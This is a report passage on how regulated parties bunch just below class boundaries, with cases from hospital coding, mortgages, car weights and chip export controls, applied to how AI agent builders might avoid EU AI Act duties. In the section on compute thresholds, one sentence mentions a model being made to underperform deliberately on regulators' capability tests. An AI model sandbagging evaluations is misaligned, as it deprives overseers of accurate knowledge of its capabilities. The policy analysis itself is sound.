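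In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) examined pneumonia and respiratory infections, two diagnosis groups that doctors often find hard to tell apart. Hospitals received about $2,000 more per patient for respiratory infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit status. These differences probably reflect how hospitals classified patients rather than how sick the patients were.

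More recent figures suggest that upcoding has continued. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, analysed almost 38 million hospital stays in five states. From 2011 to 2019, stays in the highest severity class rose by 41 percent relative to population, while the average length of all stays remained about 4.9 days. They estimated that the increase would have been only 13 percent if hospitals had coded patients as they had coded similar ones in earlier years. They associated the extra upcoding with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019.

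Some of the growth was in very specific codes. Among patients admitted for heart failure and shock, the share with a code for one form of heart failure rose from 2.7 percent in 2016 to 20.6 percent in 2019.

Not all of this recoding was false. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, note that complete reporting is costly. A hospital may leave a patient's second illness out of the record when nobody pays for the information, and start recording it when somebody does. The patient's recorded class then becomes more accurate. Crespin and colleagues count accurate recoding as upcoding, and they treat their estimate as an upper bound because they could not see patients' full medical records. Definitions also differ between studies, and Joiner, Lin and Pantano (2024), in *Upcoding in medicare*, found that estimates of the cost vary widely.

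The same doubt would apply to agents. A builder facing a €90,000 duty has good reason to check whether a cautious engineer scored its agent too high, and sometimes it will find that the engineer did. So if an agent moves down a class without any change to its code, that doesn't prove the builder gamed the score.

### The 620 credit score

Hospitals choose the codes for their own patients. American mortgage borrowers have much less control over how their loans are classified, but the loans still cluster on one side of a boundary.

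Lenders rate borrowers by FICO score, which usually falls between 500 and 800 and is higher for people who are less likely to miss payments. In the 1990s, 620 became a common cutoff. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared loans on either side of it, using data on more than a million home loans made between 2001 and 2006. All had been securitized, meaning that lenders had sold them on to investors. Among loans where borrowers gave little proof of income or assets, there were on average about 110 percent more just above 620 than just below.

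The lenders, not the borrowers, had changed their behavior at the cutoff. The number of Americans with each credit score changes smoothly around 620, and Keys and colleagues note that improving a score takes three to six months and that it is hard to reach a specific target. A pile-up therefore does not always mean that the people or products in it have changed.

Borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average default rate of 5 percent, though they should have been very slightly safer. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully. They argued that investors were more willing to buy loans above 620, and that a lender who expects to sell a loan has less reason to ask whether the borrower's job is secure.

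Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accepted that lenders checked less above the cutoff but disputed the reason. They traced the cutoff to instructions for lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of borrowers with credit scores above 660, a comprehensive review between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. It was still willing to buy loans below 620. Freddie Mac and its sister company, Fannie Mae, later built the same cutoffs into their software, and most lenders used one company's software or the other's.

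Bubb and Kaufman also explain why a sensible lender would want a cutoff. A closer review has a fixed cost per applicant, so it is worthwhile only if the applicant is risky enough. Suppose a review costs $500 and catches one in five future defaulters, and each one caught saves the lender $50,000. The review is then worth $10,000 times the applicant's chance of default, so the lender should review everyone whose chance is above 5 percent and nobody below it, even though risk rises smoothly from one applicant to the next.

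Bubb and Kaufman tested the two explanations with data that also included loans the lenders had kept. If ease of sale explained the difference, the share of loans sold should jump at 620. For ordinary-sized loans made between 2003 and 2007, the default rate jumped at that score by 3.3 percentage points from a base of 23.2 percent, but the share sold fell by 0.6 points. Very large loans showed a similar jump in defaults and a small rise of 2 points in the share sold.

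Keys and colleagues cited laws against predatory lending in New Jersey and Georgia as evidence that sales mattered. They argued that the laws made loans harder to sell, and found that the differences at 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and returned soon after. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws aimed to reduce defaults directly and had no measurable effect on the share of loans sold. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) then defended the narrower claim that, in the subprime market for low-documentation loans, both the share sold and the time it took to sell a loan affected screening.

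Bubb and Kaufman's general argument is stronger, because they could observe the share of loans sold and the first study could not. But both sides accept the finding that matters for authority taxonomies, which is that lenders relaxed their screening at the boundary and the loans on the better side of it turned out worse. An agent just below a class boundary could likewise cause more harm than one just above, because its builder no longer has to keep logs or test it.

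This does not always happen. At another cutoff, 600, Keys and colleagues found twice as many fully documented loans above the line as below, but no significant difference in defaults. They argue that the lender already had proof of the borrower's income and assets, so extra screening would have revealed less.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Carmakers in Japan have made cars heavier to move them into a class with an easier fuel-economy target. The rules relax the target in steps as weight increases, so a car just below a step has to meet a stricter target than one just above it, and adding a few kilograms can be a way to comply.

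Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, compared the actual distribution of car weights with the smooth one they would expect without the steps, and found that cars bunched at the weights where the target became easier. They estimated that manufacturers made 10 percent of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars use more fuel, which defeats the purpose of the rules, and are more dangerous to people outside the car. Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss at around $1 billion a year, which they call a back-of-the-envelope figure.

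Hospitals could move a patient into another group by changing a code, but the Japanese cars actually weighed more. A real change can therefore be worse than one on paper. The class depended on weight, whereas the government wanted to save fuel. An authority score has a similar weakness if the regulator wants to prevent harm. For example, a builder could lower the score by making an agent ask for approval so often that clerks stop reading the requests.

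A subsidy introduced in 2009 allowed Ito and Sallee to look more closely at how carmakers choose between adding weight and saving fuel. To qualify, a car model had to beat a fuel-economy target that was lower for heavier cars, so a manufacturer could improve the engine, make the car heavier, or do some of both. Ito and Sallee compared models before and after the change to estimate the cost of each adjustment, then simulated other rules. A single target for all cars removes the reason to add weight, but it is very expensive for makers of large cars and cheap for makers of small ones. In the simulations, the weight-based rules performed better than the single target even though they encouraged extra weight, unless companies could trade credits with each other.

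Bunching alone isn't enough reason to abolish a boundary. A scheme that placed the same duties on every agent would have no boundary to exploit, but a shop with a refund agent would then have to do as much paperwork as the operator of a chemical plant.

### Law schools and classes without penalties

Most of the agent schemes in the previous section carry no legal penalties, but they may still influence what builders do. The *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings have no legal force either, yet the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that American law schools changed their behavior in response to them.

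Espeland and Sauder interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members, according to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*. Most law schools had adopted strategies to influence their position, and many were spending heavily in what Espeland and Sauder called a kind of "arms race". The rankings affected even trivial decisions. *Rating the Rankings* (Contexts, 2009), their own short account, describes schools devoting substantial resources to improving their numbers, whether or not this had any educational merit.

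Espeland and Sauder call this reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour because someone is observing or measuring them. They identify two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If good applicants choose the higher-ranked of two nearly equal schools, that school will soon have better students and deserve its rank. The other is commensuration, which means expressing different qualities as amounts of a single thing. A free legal clinic and a large library are hard to compare until a formula gives each a weight, and a dean who knows the formula can see which one to cut.

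The first mechanism requires applicants to pay attention to the rankings. Sauder and Lancaster's study of admissions, *Do Rankings Matter?*, found that rankings affected the decisions of both students and schools.

Builders have little reason to react to a taxonomy that imposes no duties, unless their customers act on it. If large companies refused to buy any agent in ARC's high-risk tier, the lost sales would take the place of C in the model, and builders would try to stay out of that tier. A builder whose customers associated high autonomy with quality might instead exaggerate its agent's autonomy to reach the fifth level of a research scheme, though both effects are predictions.

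Rankings probably provoke a stronger reaction than classes do. One school can rise only if another falls, so every school has a rival to overtake. But any number of agents can share the light class, and a builder whose agent is far from a boundary can ignore it. The interviews show in detail how schools responded but give no measure like Ito and Sallee's 110 kilograms. Administrators may also overstate the influence of rankings they dislike.

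### When moving down is what the rule intends

Bunching can also be a sign that the rule is working. A producer who wanted a score of 11 but builds an agent scoring just under 10 has given its agent less authority. If authority makes agents dangerous, the rule has reduced the danger without anyone having to write a risk assessment. In the first version of the invented case, before relabelling was possible, all 300 producers who moved had actually reduced their agents' authority, by an average of 1.5 points.

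Carmakers in North America have responded to notches in this way. The United States and Canada tax or reward cars according to fuel-economy thresholds, and Joel Slemrod and James Sallee studied how manufacturers reacted. R&D World reported that companies changed the weight of their cars, improved the rolling resistance of the tyres and added aerodynamic features to get past the thresholds. Those cars do use less fuel, but for more than thirty years the companies did just enough to qualify. They had no reason to take a car further past a threshold, even when they could easily have done so.

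Whether a real reduction is good news also depends on how much harm the duties would have prevented. Suppose an agent causes €20,000 of harm a year for each point of its score, and the duties would prevent a quarter of it. Without any rule, the agent with a score of 11 would cause €220,000 of harm. If its producer kept the score at 11 and met the duties, the harm would be €165,000. If the producer lowered the score to 9.9 and escaped the duties, the harm would be €198,000, which is better than having no rule but worse than compliance. If the duties prevented only a twentieth of the harm, compliance would leave €209,000, and lowering the score would be better.

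The regulator can therefore welcome an agent's move into the lighter class only if the agent really does less and the duties it escapes would not have achieved more than that reduction does. A count of agents by class shows neither, and the second is hard to learn because the agents that moved no longer have to report anything.

### What makes bunching large or small

According to the formula, more producers move when the duty is expensive and when moving costs them little. Norwegian hospitals illustrate a weak incentive. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* examined pairs of diagnosis groups whose price changes were small compared with those in the American reform of 1988. Even a change of 20 percentage points in the share of funding tied to hospitals' activity seems to have changed coding only marginally. The analysis pooled all the hospitals and groups,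 so it could have hidden larger effects in a few of them.

Some producers can move across a class boundary much more easily than others. A carmaker can add weight to a car fairly easily, but a company that shrinks to stay under a size limit loses business. Ito and Sallee mention research on the American Clean Air Act, which exempts sufficiently small firms in polluted counties. The researchers found that firms chose to locate in counties where the rules did not apply, but found no evidence that firms adjusted their size. Some livestock farms, however, did stay small enough to qualify for milder regulation.

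Relabelling is easiest where the classes are vague. Hospitals could easily relabel pneumonia and respiratory infections because an honest doctor could confuse the two. *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices in New York State* compared how different hospitals coded the same patients, all on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A patient was 2.5 percentage points more likely to receive at least one commonly upcoded secondary diagnosis at a hospital where 40 percent of patients had private insurance than at one where 10 percent did. Diagnoses that hospitals rarely upcode showed no such difference.

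Enforcement discourages relabelling. Silverman and Skinner's measure of upcoding fell significantly after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity had made the practice risky.

Competition can lead an industry to game a class boundary even if many of its managers would prefer not to. Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that not-for-profit hospitals surrounded by for-profit ones upcoded almost as much as their neighbours. The 1988 reform gave hospitals a chance to raise their operating margins by five percentage points or more through upcoding alone. In *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, Dafny and Dranove (2006) found that hospitals with more unused room to upcode were more likely to replace their management.

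Bunching also requires producers near the boundary who know where it is. If every agent on the market scored either 3 or 18, a boundary at 10 would cause no bunching with the costs in the invented case. If the boundary is vague, cautious producers will keep well away from it while bold ones will claim to be below it, so the agents will be spread out instead of clustered just below a line.

Providers could easily move many agents below a class boundary. Changing the refund agent's limit from $500 to $499 takes a few seconds, whereas a carmaker has to redesign a car. Where the provider also assigns the class and the definitions are unclear, relabelling the agent should be easy too. Providers are therefore likely to bunch heavily just below any boundary that depends on a software setting and triggers duties that are expensive to meet.

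Clustering should be weaker where the class depends on what the product is for. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot leave the employment category of the EU AI Act without giving up its customers. In appliedAI's exercise, most human-resources systems were clear cases and most finance systems were unclear. If this reasoning is right, providers of finance agents will relabel their products far more than human-resources providers once the high-risk duties apply.

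## How AI builders move systems into lighter classes

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so providers of agents have had little need to dodge them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) tries to predict how companies will do it. It looks for places where a company could follow the Act's wording and still defeat its purpose, much as a security tester looks for flaws in software. Legal scholars call this avoision, because it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

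Yew and colleagues included a tactic only if it complied with the letter of the law, went against its intent and made economic sense for the company. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. The Act's highest fines are €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. A company therefore has a reason to avoid the duties, but a much stronger reason not to break the law openly.

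### Scope, exemptions and categories

The paper groups the tactics into three tiers, according to how much of the Act a company would escape.

Tactics in the scope tier take a product outside the Act altogether. For example, an AI company might wrap its model in conventional rule-based software and claim that the result is not an AI system, which Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing". Some seed producers did something similar when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They altered their seeds with radiation and chemicals instead, which produced crops that had similar qualities but did not count as genetically modified.

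In the exemptions tier, a company claims one of the Act's exceptions, such as those for scientific research and open-source software. Japan long used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. A company could similarly describe a live trial of its agent as research. The open-source exception would be less useful to the provider of a refund agent, because it does not cover systems with transparency duties, such as agents that talk to customers.

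In the categories tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter category. It can try to change what type of AI it appears to sell, how risky the product appears, or which company counts as the provider. Most tactics that affect an agent's authority are in this tier.

Yew and colleagues found "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act. They rely mostly on precedents from other areas of law, often in other countries, and warn that courts may reject some of the tactics. Their list is therefore good evidence of the tactics a company could try, but very weak evidence that companies use them.

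### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its use is listed in Annex III. The reasoning is that some software used in hiring, for example, has no real influence on who gets the job. The system has to meet only one of four conditions, and the provider decides for itself whether it does, then documents its reasons and registers the system. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

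In its draft guidelines, the European Commission narrowly interprets the conditions for leaving the high-risk class, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. But it doesn't require a separate assessment of how dangerous the system is, so a system that meets a condition can leave the class even if some risk remains.

Suppose the shop with the refund agent also uses it to help with hiring. Under the first condition, the agent may perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples come from school admissions and visa files, but by analogy the shop's agent could sort applications by vacancy, turn scans into text, mark exact duplicates or flag incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant. The condition would no longer cover the agent if it scored the applications or labelled some "less useful", because it would then be making a value judgement.

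An agent may also improve work that a person has already finished. Once the manager has written her assessment of a candidate, the agent can make it clearer or point out a contradiction. It may not reach a materially different conclusion, and its changes must not affect the candidate's legal or economic position. The Commission notes that lawmakers deliberately wrote "improve" rather than "review".

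The condition on decision patterns covers systems that look for patterns in past decisions or deviations from them. The Act's example is software that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. This condition allows more influence than the others because a person may change a decision after seeing what the system found. But the person must complete the original assessment first, and the system may only compare that assessment with earlier ones, not propose a new outcome. Any change requires a proper human review of both the original evidence and the discrepancy.

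The remaining condition covers preparatory work done before an assessment begins, such as indexing, searching or finding the applicable legal provisions. The agent may give the manager general information, but if it recommends a particular candidate, the Commission considers that it plays a decisive part in the decision.

A system that profiles people stays in the high-risk class even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work, so an agent that ranks job applicants on their personal records is profiling them. The Commission gives a less obvious example, a system that checks a company's recruitment decisions for departures from earlier patterns. That system might have been exempt under the condition on patterns, but it stays in the high-risk class because it also evaluates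 the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The exemption therefore depends more on an agent's influence over a decision than on its authority. It could cover an agent that files applications without supervision but not one that only recommends a candidate.

### Adding a person who approves

A human veneer is a human step that changes a system's class but barely changes its decisions. The shop could have a clerk click "approve" on every refund. If she approves them all without reading them, customers get the same refunds a little later. The agent formally no longer has authority to pay, but it has almost as much autonomy as before.

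Yew and colleagues expect companies to use veneers to escape the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires a machine-based system with some independence from human involvement. A company could argue that software that only advises, and can do nothing until a person acts, runs partly "on humans" and has no real autonomy. If the argument succeeded, the company would have no duties under the Act, including the duty to design for human oversight, which might have stopped staff from approving everything the software recommends. Yew and colleagues object that people rely too heavily on AI advice and often pass on its mistakes.

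The company's argument looks weak because the definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system. A system that works out for itself whom to recommend seems to meet the definition, whether or not a person then acts on the recommendation.

A company could also run the agent outside the EU, show its output to an employee there, and have the employee send a decision to the European customer. The Act covers foreign providers if their system's output is used in the EU, but the company would argue that only a human decision had entered the EU. The Act's preamble partly addresses this by covering output that a company intends for use in the EU, but Yew and colleagues think the company could still dispute whether the AI system had produced what the customer received.

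The European Commission gives builders much less room to use human approval to move a system on the Annex III list into a lighter class. Approval doesn't change the system's intended purpose, so it doesn't change the class. It matters to the exemption only as evidence of what the system does. If the manager reads every application herself and the agent just files them, her work helps to show that the agent's task is procedural. But ranking applicants doesn't become procedural because she approves the agent's ranking.

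Human veneers are still only a prediction under the AI Act. The closest parallel Yew and colleagues offer is from American medical device regulation, where legal scholars have argued that a company can sometimes avoid regulation by having a medical professional review the software's output. Their argument is about what the law permits and does not show how many companies have done this.

Veneers of human approval would work better against schemes that sort agents by the human's role. A clerk's approval could move the refund agent from the fourth level to the third in ExxonMobil's scheme, or from A3 to A2 in Liu and Liu's clinical scheme. Liu and Liu require informed approval, which rules out a clerk who approves without reading. But an assessor would have to watch her work to know whether she reads, because the software and the written procedure look the same either way.

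### Splitting the work among several agents

The shop could replace its refund agent with three smaller ones. The first summarises the customer's complaint, the second recommends a refund, and the third pays whatever the second recommends. When the agents are assessed separately, the second has no access to money and the third makes no decisions. But if no person reviews the recommendations, the three agents together pay the same refunds as the original agent did.

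Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, predicts that companies will break up high-risk systems in this way, or rebrand them, without making them much less harmful, but gives no data. Splitting an agent would not by itself prove that a company wanted a lighter class, because engineers often divide work among agents for technical reasons. Both ExxonMobil systems described earlier consist of smaller agents under a supervisor.

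The European Commission assesses linked agents as a whole if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. A module that would qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption on its own loses it if the combined system influences key aspects of a high-risk decision. In hiring, for example, an agent that only extracts qualifications from CVs would be part of a high-risk system if it passed them to another agent that scored the candidates.

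A component can stay outside the high-risk class if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't supply output that materially influences a case. For instance, a builder might have an agent that archives old applications and sends nothing to the agent that scores new candidates.

The draft is less clear about when linked agents must be assessed together. One paragraph requires joint assessment only if the agents together serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph seems to rule out the exemption for any system that forms part of an agentic system, and its cross-reference leads to a passage about the difference between people and companies. Read literally, the later paragraph could remove the archiving agent's exemption just because it works as part of a larger set of agents. The narrower reading makes more sense, but the Commission would need to correct the text to settle the matter.

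Even a clear rule would be hard to apply if the three agents came from three companies. Each provider would know what its own agent did, and perhaps only the shop would know that the three agents were connected.

### Describing the purpose narrowly or broadly

Since a system's class depends on its intended purpose, a provider may be able to change it by editing a document. Yew and colleagues think that providers have an incentive to consider few of the ways customers might use a product. The company that sells the shop its agent could describe it as a tool for retail refunds, although it can read job applications just as easily. The company would then have fewer uses to test, but the agent's behavior would not change.

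Narrowing the purpose can also be honest compliance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers companies that sell general platforms for agents and cannot predict what their customers will do. It suggests that they either exclude uses such as employment, credit and healthcare, both in the contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest class they can foresee. The technical restriction reduces what the agent does, for example by making it refuse to rank CVs, whereas a contractual exclusion alone would leave it able to rank them.

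The European Commission would still treat an agent as high-risk if the provider's terms of service prohibited its use in hiring but a video on the provider's website showed a manager choosing candidates with it. The Commission would have more difficulty doing so if the marketing were as narrow as the terms, because the Act treats a use outside the intended purpose as misuse, even when the provider could have foreseen it.

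Some critics object to relying on a stated purpose at all. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls this the Act's "foundational flaw", because an agent works out new ways to reach a goal while it runs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, similarly argue that the Act assumes systems with clear limits and fairly stable risks. If a manager told the shop's agent to arrange Saturday's staffing, it might rank employees by reliability, though neither the provider nor the shop had described such a use. The agent would be doing the kind of work the Act classifies as high-risk without anyone having manipulated its classification.

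A provider could also do the opposite and present its product as general-purpose. In an example from Yew and colleagues, an AI system for assessing students is high-risk, but a general-purpose model has lighter duties, even if it belongs to the class of models with systemic risk. A company could present its product as a general model that schools happen to use, so students would get the same product with fewer safeguards. Companies do sell schools products that they describe as general, and Yew and colleagues take this as a sign that providers may already be doing this. But a company may describe its product as general because it is, so these products aren't evidence of avoision.

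For agents, this tactic should usually fail. An agent is a system built on a model, and a company that provides both has both sets of duties, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains. The Commission's draft position on products sold for all kinds of work also makes a broad description risky, so providers will have another reason to describe their agents narrowly if the final guidelines keep that position.

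### Passing the provider role downstream

A narrow purpose also helps a provider pass its role to a customer. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer that puts the agent to a high-risk use becomes its provider. If the shop began to rank job applicants with an agent sold only for refunds, the shop would have to produce the technical documentation and manage the risks. The agent would rank applicants the same way whichever company was responsible, but the shop may be less able to carry out these duties because it probably knows very little about how the model works.

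Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the companies that make models, those that build systems and those that use them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an original provider that neither restricts its platform's purpose nor prepares for stricter rules could still have a provider's duties if a customer uses the platform for high-risk work, or at least have to assist that customer.

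Customers also have an incentive to avoid the role of provider, which a company takes on when it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Yew and colleagues expect customers to adapt systems with written prompts instead of further training, and to argue that the modification was not substantial. For example, an employer might give a recruitment agent ten pages of instructions on which candidates to prefer. The agent could then rank people just as it would after retraining, while the employer kept the lighter duties of a deployer.

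Companies have already shifted responsibility this way under EU data-protection law, which also assigns duties by role. Yew and colleagues report that Microsoft declined to give students information about their data, saying that their school was the responsible party. For agents under the AI Act, the tactic is still a prediction. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so its draft on classification lists the ways a company can become a provider but leaves most details open.

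### The guidelines are still a draft

The European Commission published these answers as a draft on 19 May 2026 and had apparently not adopted a final version by late November. Its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July as the end of the public consultation and still describes formal adoption as a future step. The round-up of official news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, lists a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights but no final guidelines on classification.

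The final text may differ, but market surveillance authorities will enforce it either way. They can reassess a system that its provider has exempted and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. That purpose may be hard to prove, since an honest provider and a dishonest one could write the same description of a refund agent.

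### Thresholds for training compute

Some tactics apply to the model an agent runs on. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as carrying systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider has extra duties, such as testing the model against attacks and reporting serious incidents.

This threshold is a notch, and Yew and colleagues describe several ways to stay below it. A developer could build a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one, or train a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation). It could also spread training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total. Distillation is common, but Yew and colleagues give no example of its use to avoid the threshold. A developer might also deliberately make a model underperform on regulators' capability tests.

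A company that modifies someone else's model faces a different threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, it becomes the provider of a model only if the modification uses more than one-third as much compute as the original training, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. If the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, another company could use up to 10²⁵ without becoming the provider. Critics say the rule catches some harmless modifications and misses some important ones. For instance, a much smaller amount of training might teach a model to handle payments.

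These figures come from the developers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups and several researchers and politicians asked the EU to build the capacity to check the figures.

Compute is a poor guide to an agent's authority, because the same model could run one agent that only drafts replies to customers and another that pays refunds of any size.

### Nvidia's chips for China

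The AI industry has a documented case of a company repeatedly designing products to fit under a regulatory threshold, though the products were hardware, not agents. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip met both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

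About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing score, but its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with a slower link.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department replaced the limit on link speed with new limits on the processing score and on that score divided by the chip's area. The new limits covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 2,368, below the 2,400 at which controls began for a chip with its ratio of score to area.

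| Chip | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Processing score | US restriction on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 2022 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 2023 |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 2022 |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 2023 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2025 |

The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training models. But its memory was faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with about 3.4, which is useful for running models after training. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to chips with similar memory or link speeds. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences.

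Nvidia complied with the rules as written by making real changes to its chips. The A800 had a slower link between chips, and the H20 performed fewer operations. An official who wanted only to slow the links would have counted the A800 as a success, but the government's later changes to the rules show that it wanted more. Each time, the government had limited one property, and Nvidia had kept the others that its customers valued.

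The government could also see what had happened, because Nvidia's customers needed the specifications and anyone could compare them with the limits. A regulator would find it harder to notice that a company had lowered an agent's spending limit by a dollar or hired a clerk to approve every refund.

### When avoiding a class produces something useful

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes may be inherent in written law and that exploiting them can sometimes lead to innovation that benefits society. They don't develop the point, but some of their examples fit it. A developer that learns to match a large model with less training compute may have wanted only to stay below the threshold, but the method could also save energy and let smaller companies compete.

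Builders could do the same with authority. ExxonMobil's scheme lets a third-level agent act without prior approval if people can reverse what it does. A shop that wanted to keep its refund agent at that level might hold every payment for 24 hours and give staff a button to cancel it. The shop would have added the delay to get a lighter class, but its staff could then stop a mistaken refund before the money left the account.

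## Driving automation levels as a working precedent

California has attached duties to automated cars since 2014, so cars offer a longer record than AI agents of how companies respond to such duties and what regulators learn from them. The usual levels of driving automation come from J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International first issued in January 2014. SAE took five levels from Germany's highway research institute and added a sixth. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

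### The six levels

J3016 sorts automation by how a person and a system share what SAE calls the dynamic driving task. The task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, and responding to what happens there. It does not include choosing where to go or when to leave.

At Level 0, a person does all the driving, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency. At Level 1, the system either steers or controls the speed, as adaptive cruise control does. At Level 2, it does both, but the driver still watches the road and steps in when necessary.

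At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may stop supervising but has to take over when the system alerts them, or when something obvious breaks, such as the suspension. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, for example by pulling over, so the person can sleep. Level 5 removes Level 4's restriction to certain conditions, so the system can drive wherever a typical human driver could.

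SAE International's short summary, *Automated Driving*, calls the line between Levels 2 and 3 a key distinction. The line depends on who performs the driving task, not on how much of the steering the car does. The online guide *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. So the person in a Level 2 car is driving the whole time, even if that car steers itself for an hour on a motorway and a Level 3 car does so for only ten minutes in a traffic jam.

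A feature's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do. SAE describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively identify them. Two cars might therefore change lanes and stop at lights in the same way until something goes wrong, but belong to different levels because only one manufacturer requires the driver to watch the road.

SAE's levels describe the role that a person is supposed to have, so a Level 2 car remains Level 2 even if its driver stops watching the road. This makes the levels closer to authority than to autonomy, as this report uses the terms. By the same logic, the refund agent would keep its lower level even if the clerk approved every payment without reading it.

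SAE also assigns levels to features instead of whole cars. One car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant and Level 4 valet parking. Doing the same for the refund agent would help, because small and large refunds could each have their own level.

SAE intended its driving automation levels to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers decide which systems a law covers, and give engineers, lawyers and journalists a shorthand. Designers of agent schemes borrowed the idea of levels because they also need to establish who is doing the work at a given moment. Soder and colleagues' liability levels, for instance, draw on the law for self-driving cars.

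### Uber's cars in San Francisco

California requires a permit to test a car with autonomous technology, which state law defines as technology capable of driving without a person's active physical control or monitoring. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) equates this with Levels 3 to 5 in its regulations. A permit holder had to train its test drivers, carry insurance, report crashes and file a yearly report on disengagements, the times when a car left autonomous mode.

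In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in modified Volvos, with an employee behind the wheel of each car but no autonomous-vehicle permit. Uber argued that the cars were not autonomous under the law because they could not drive without the employee's monitoring, so they didn't need a permit, just as a Tesla using Autopilot driver assistance didn't. California's DMV disagreed and cancelled the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no permit, and obtained a California permit the following year.

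The $150 application fee can hardly explain the dispute. A permit also required public reports on crashes and disengagements, but Uber said it was acting on principle.

Under the 2021 edition of J3016, a feature that a manufacturer designs for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Otherwise every prototype would count as Level 2 until the company removed the driver, and rules for testing with a driver would cover almost nothing.

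In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone. Uber had argued for the lighter class in California on the grounds that operators like her would monitor the cars.

### Tesla's Level 2 systems

In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla classified both Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving as Level 2, because a driver had to supervise them. This meant customers could use the systems on public roads without a testing permit, and Tesla did not have to report how often drivers took over. Uber needed a state permit and had to train its test drivers before they could supervise its cars in San Francisco. Tesla owners could supervise their cars on the same streets with only an ordinary driving licence.

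Tesla's Level 2 classification fits J3016 as long as the feature it sells needs a supervising driver. But Tesla sold the software as "Full Self-Driving Capability", which suggested that the car would one day drive itself. Level 2 is correct if each release is judged on its own, but if the intended product is a driverless car, customers using the unfinished version look rather like test drivers. J3016 refers to the "production design intent" and leaves the manufacturer to state it. The DMV said in early 2022 that it was reconsidering its view of the software.

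California eventually acted against Tesla's marketing. From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law.

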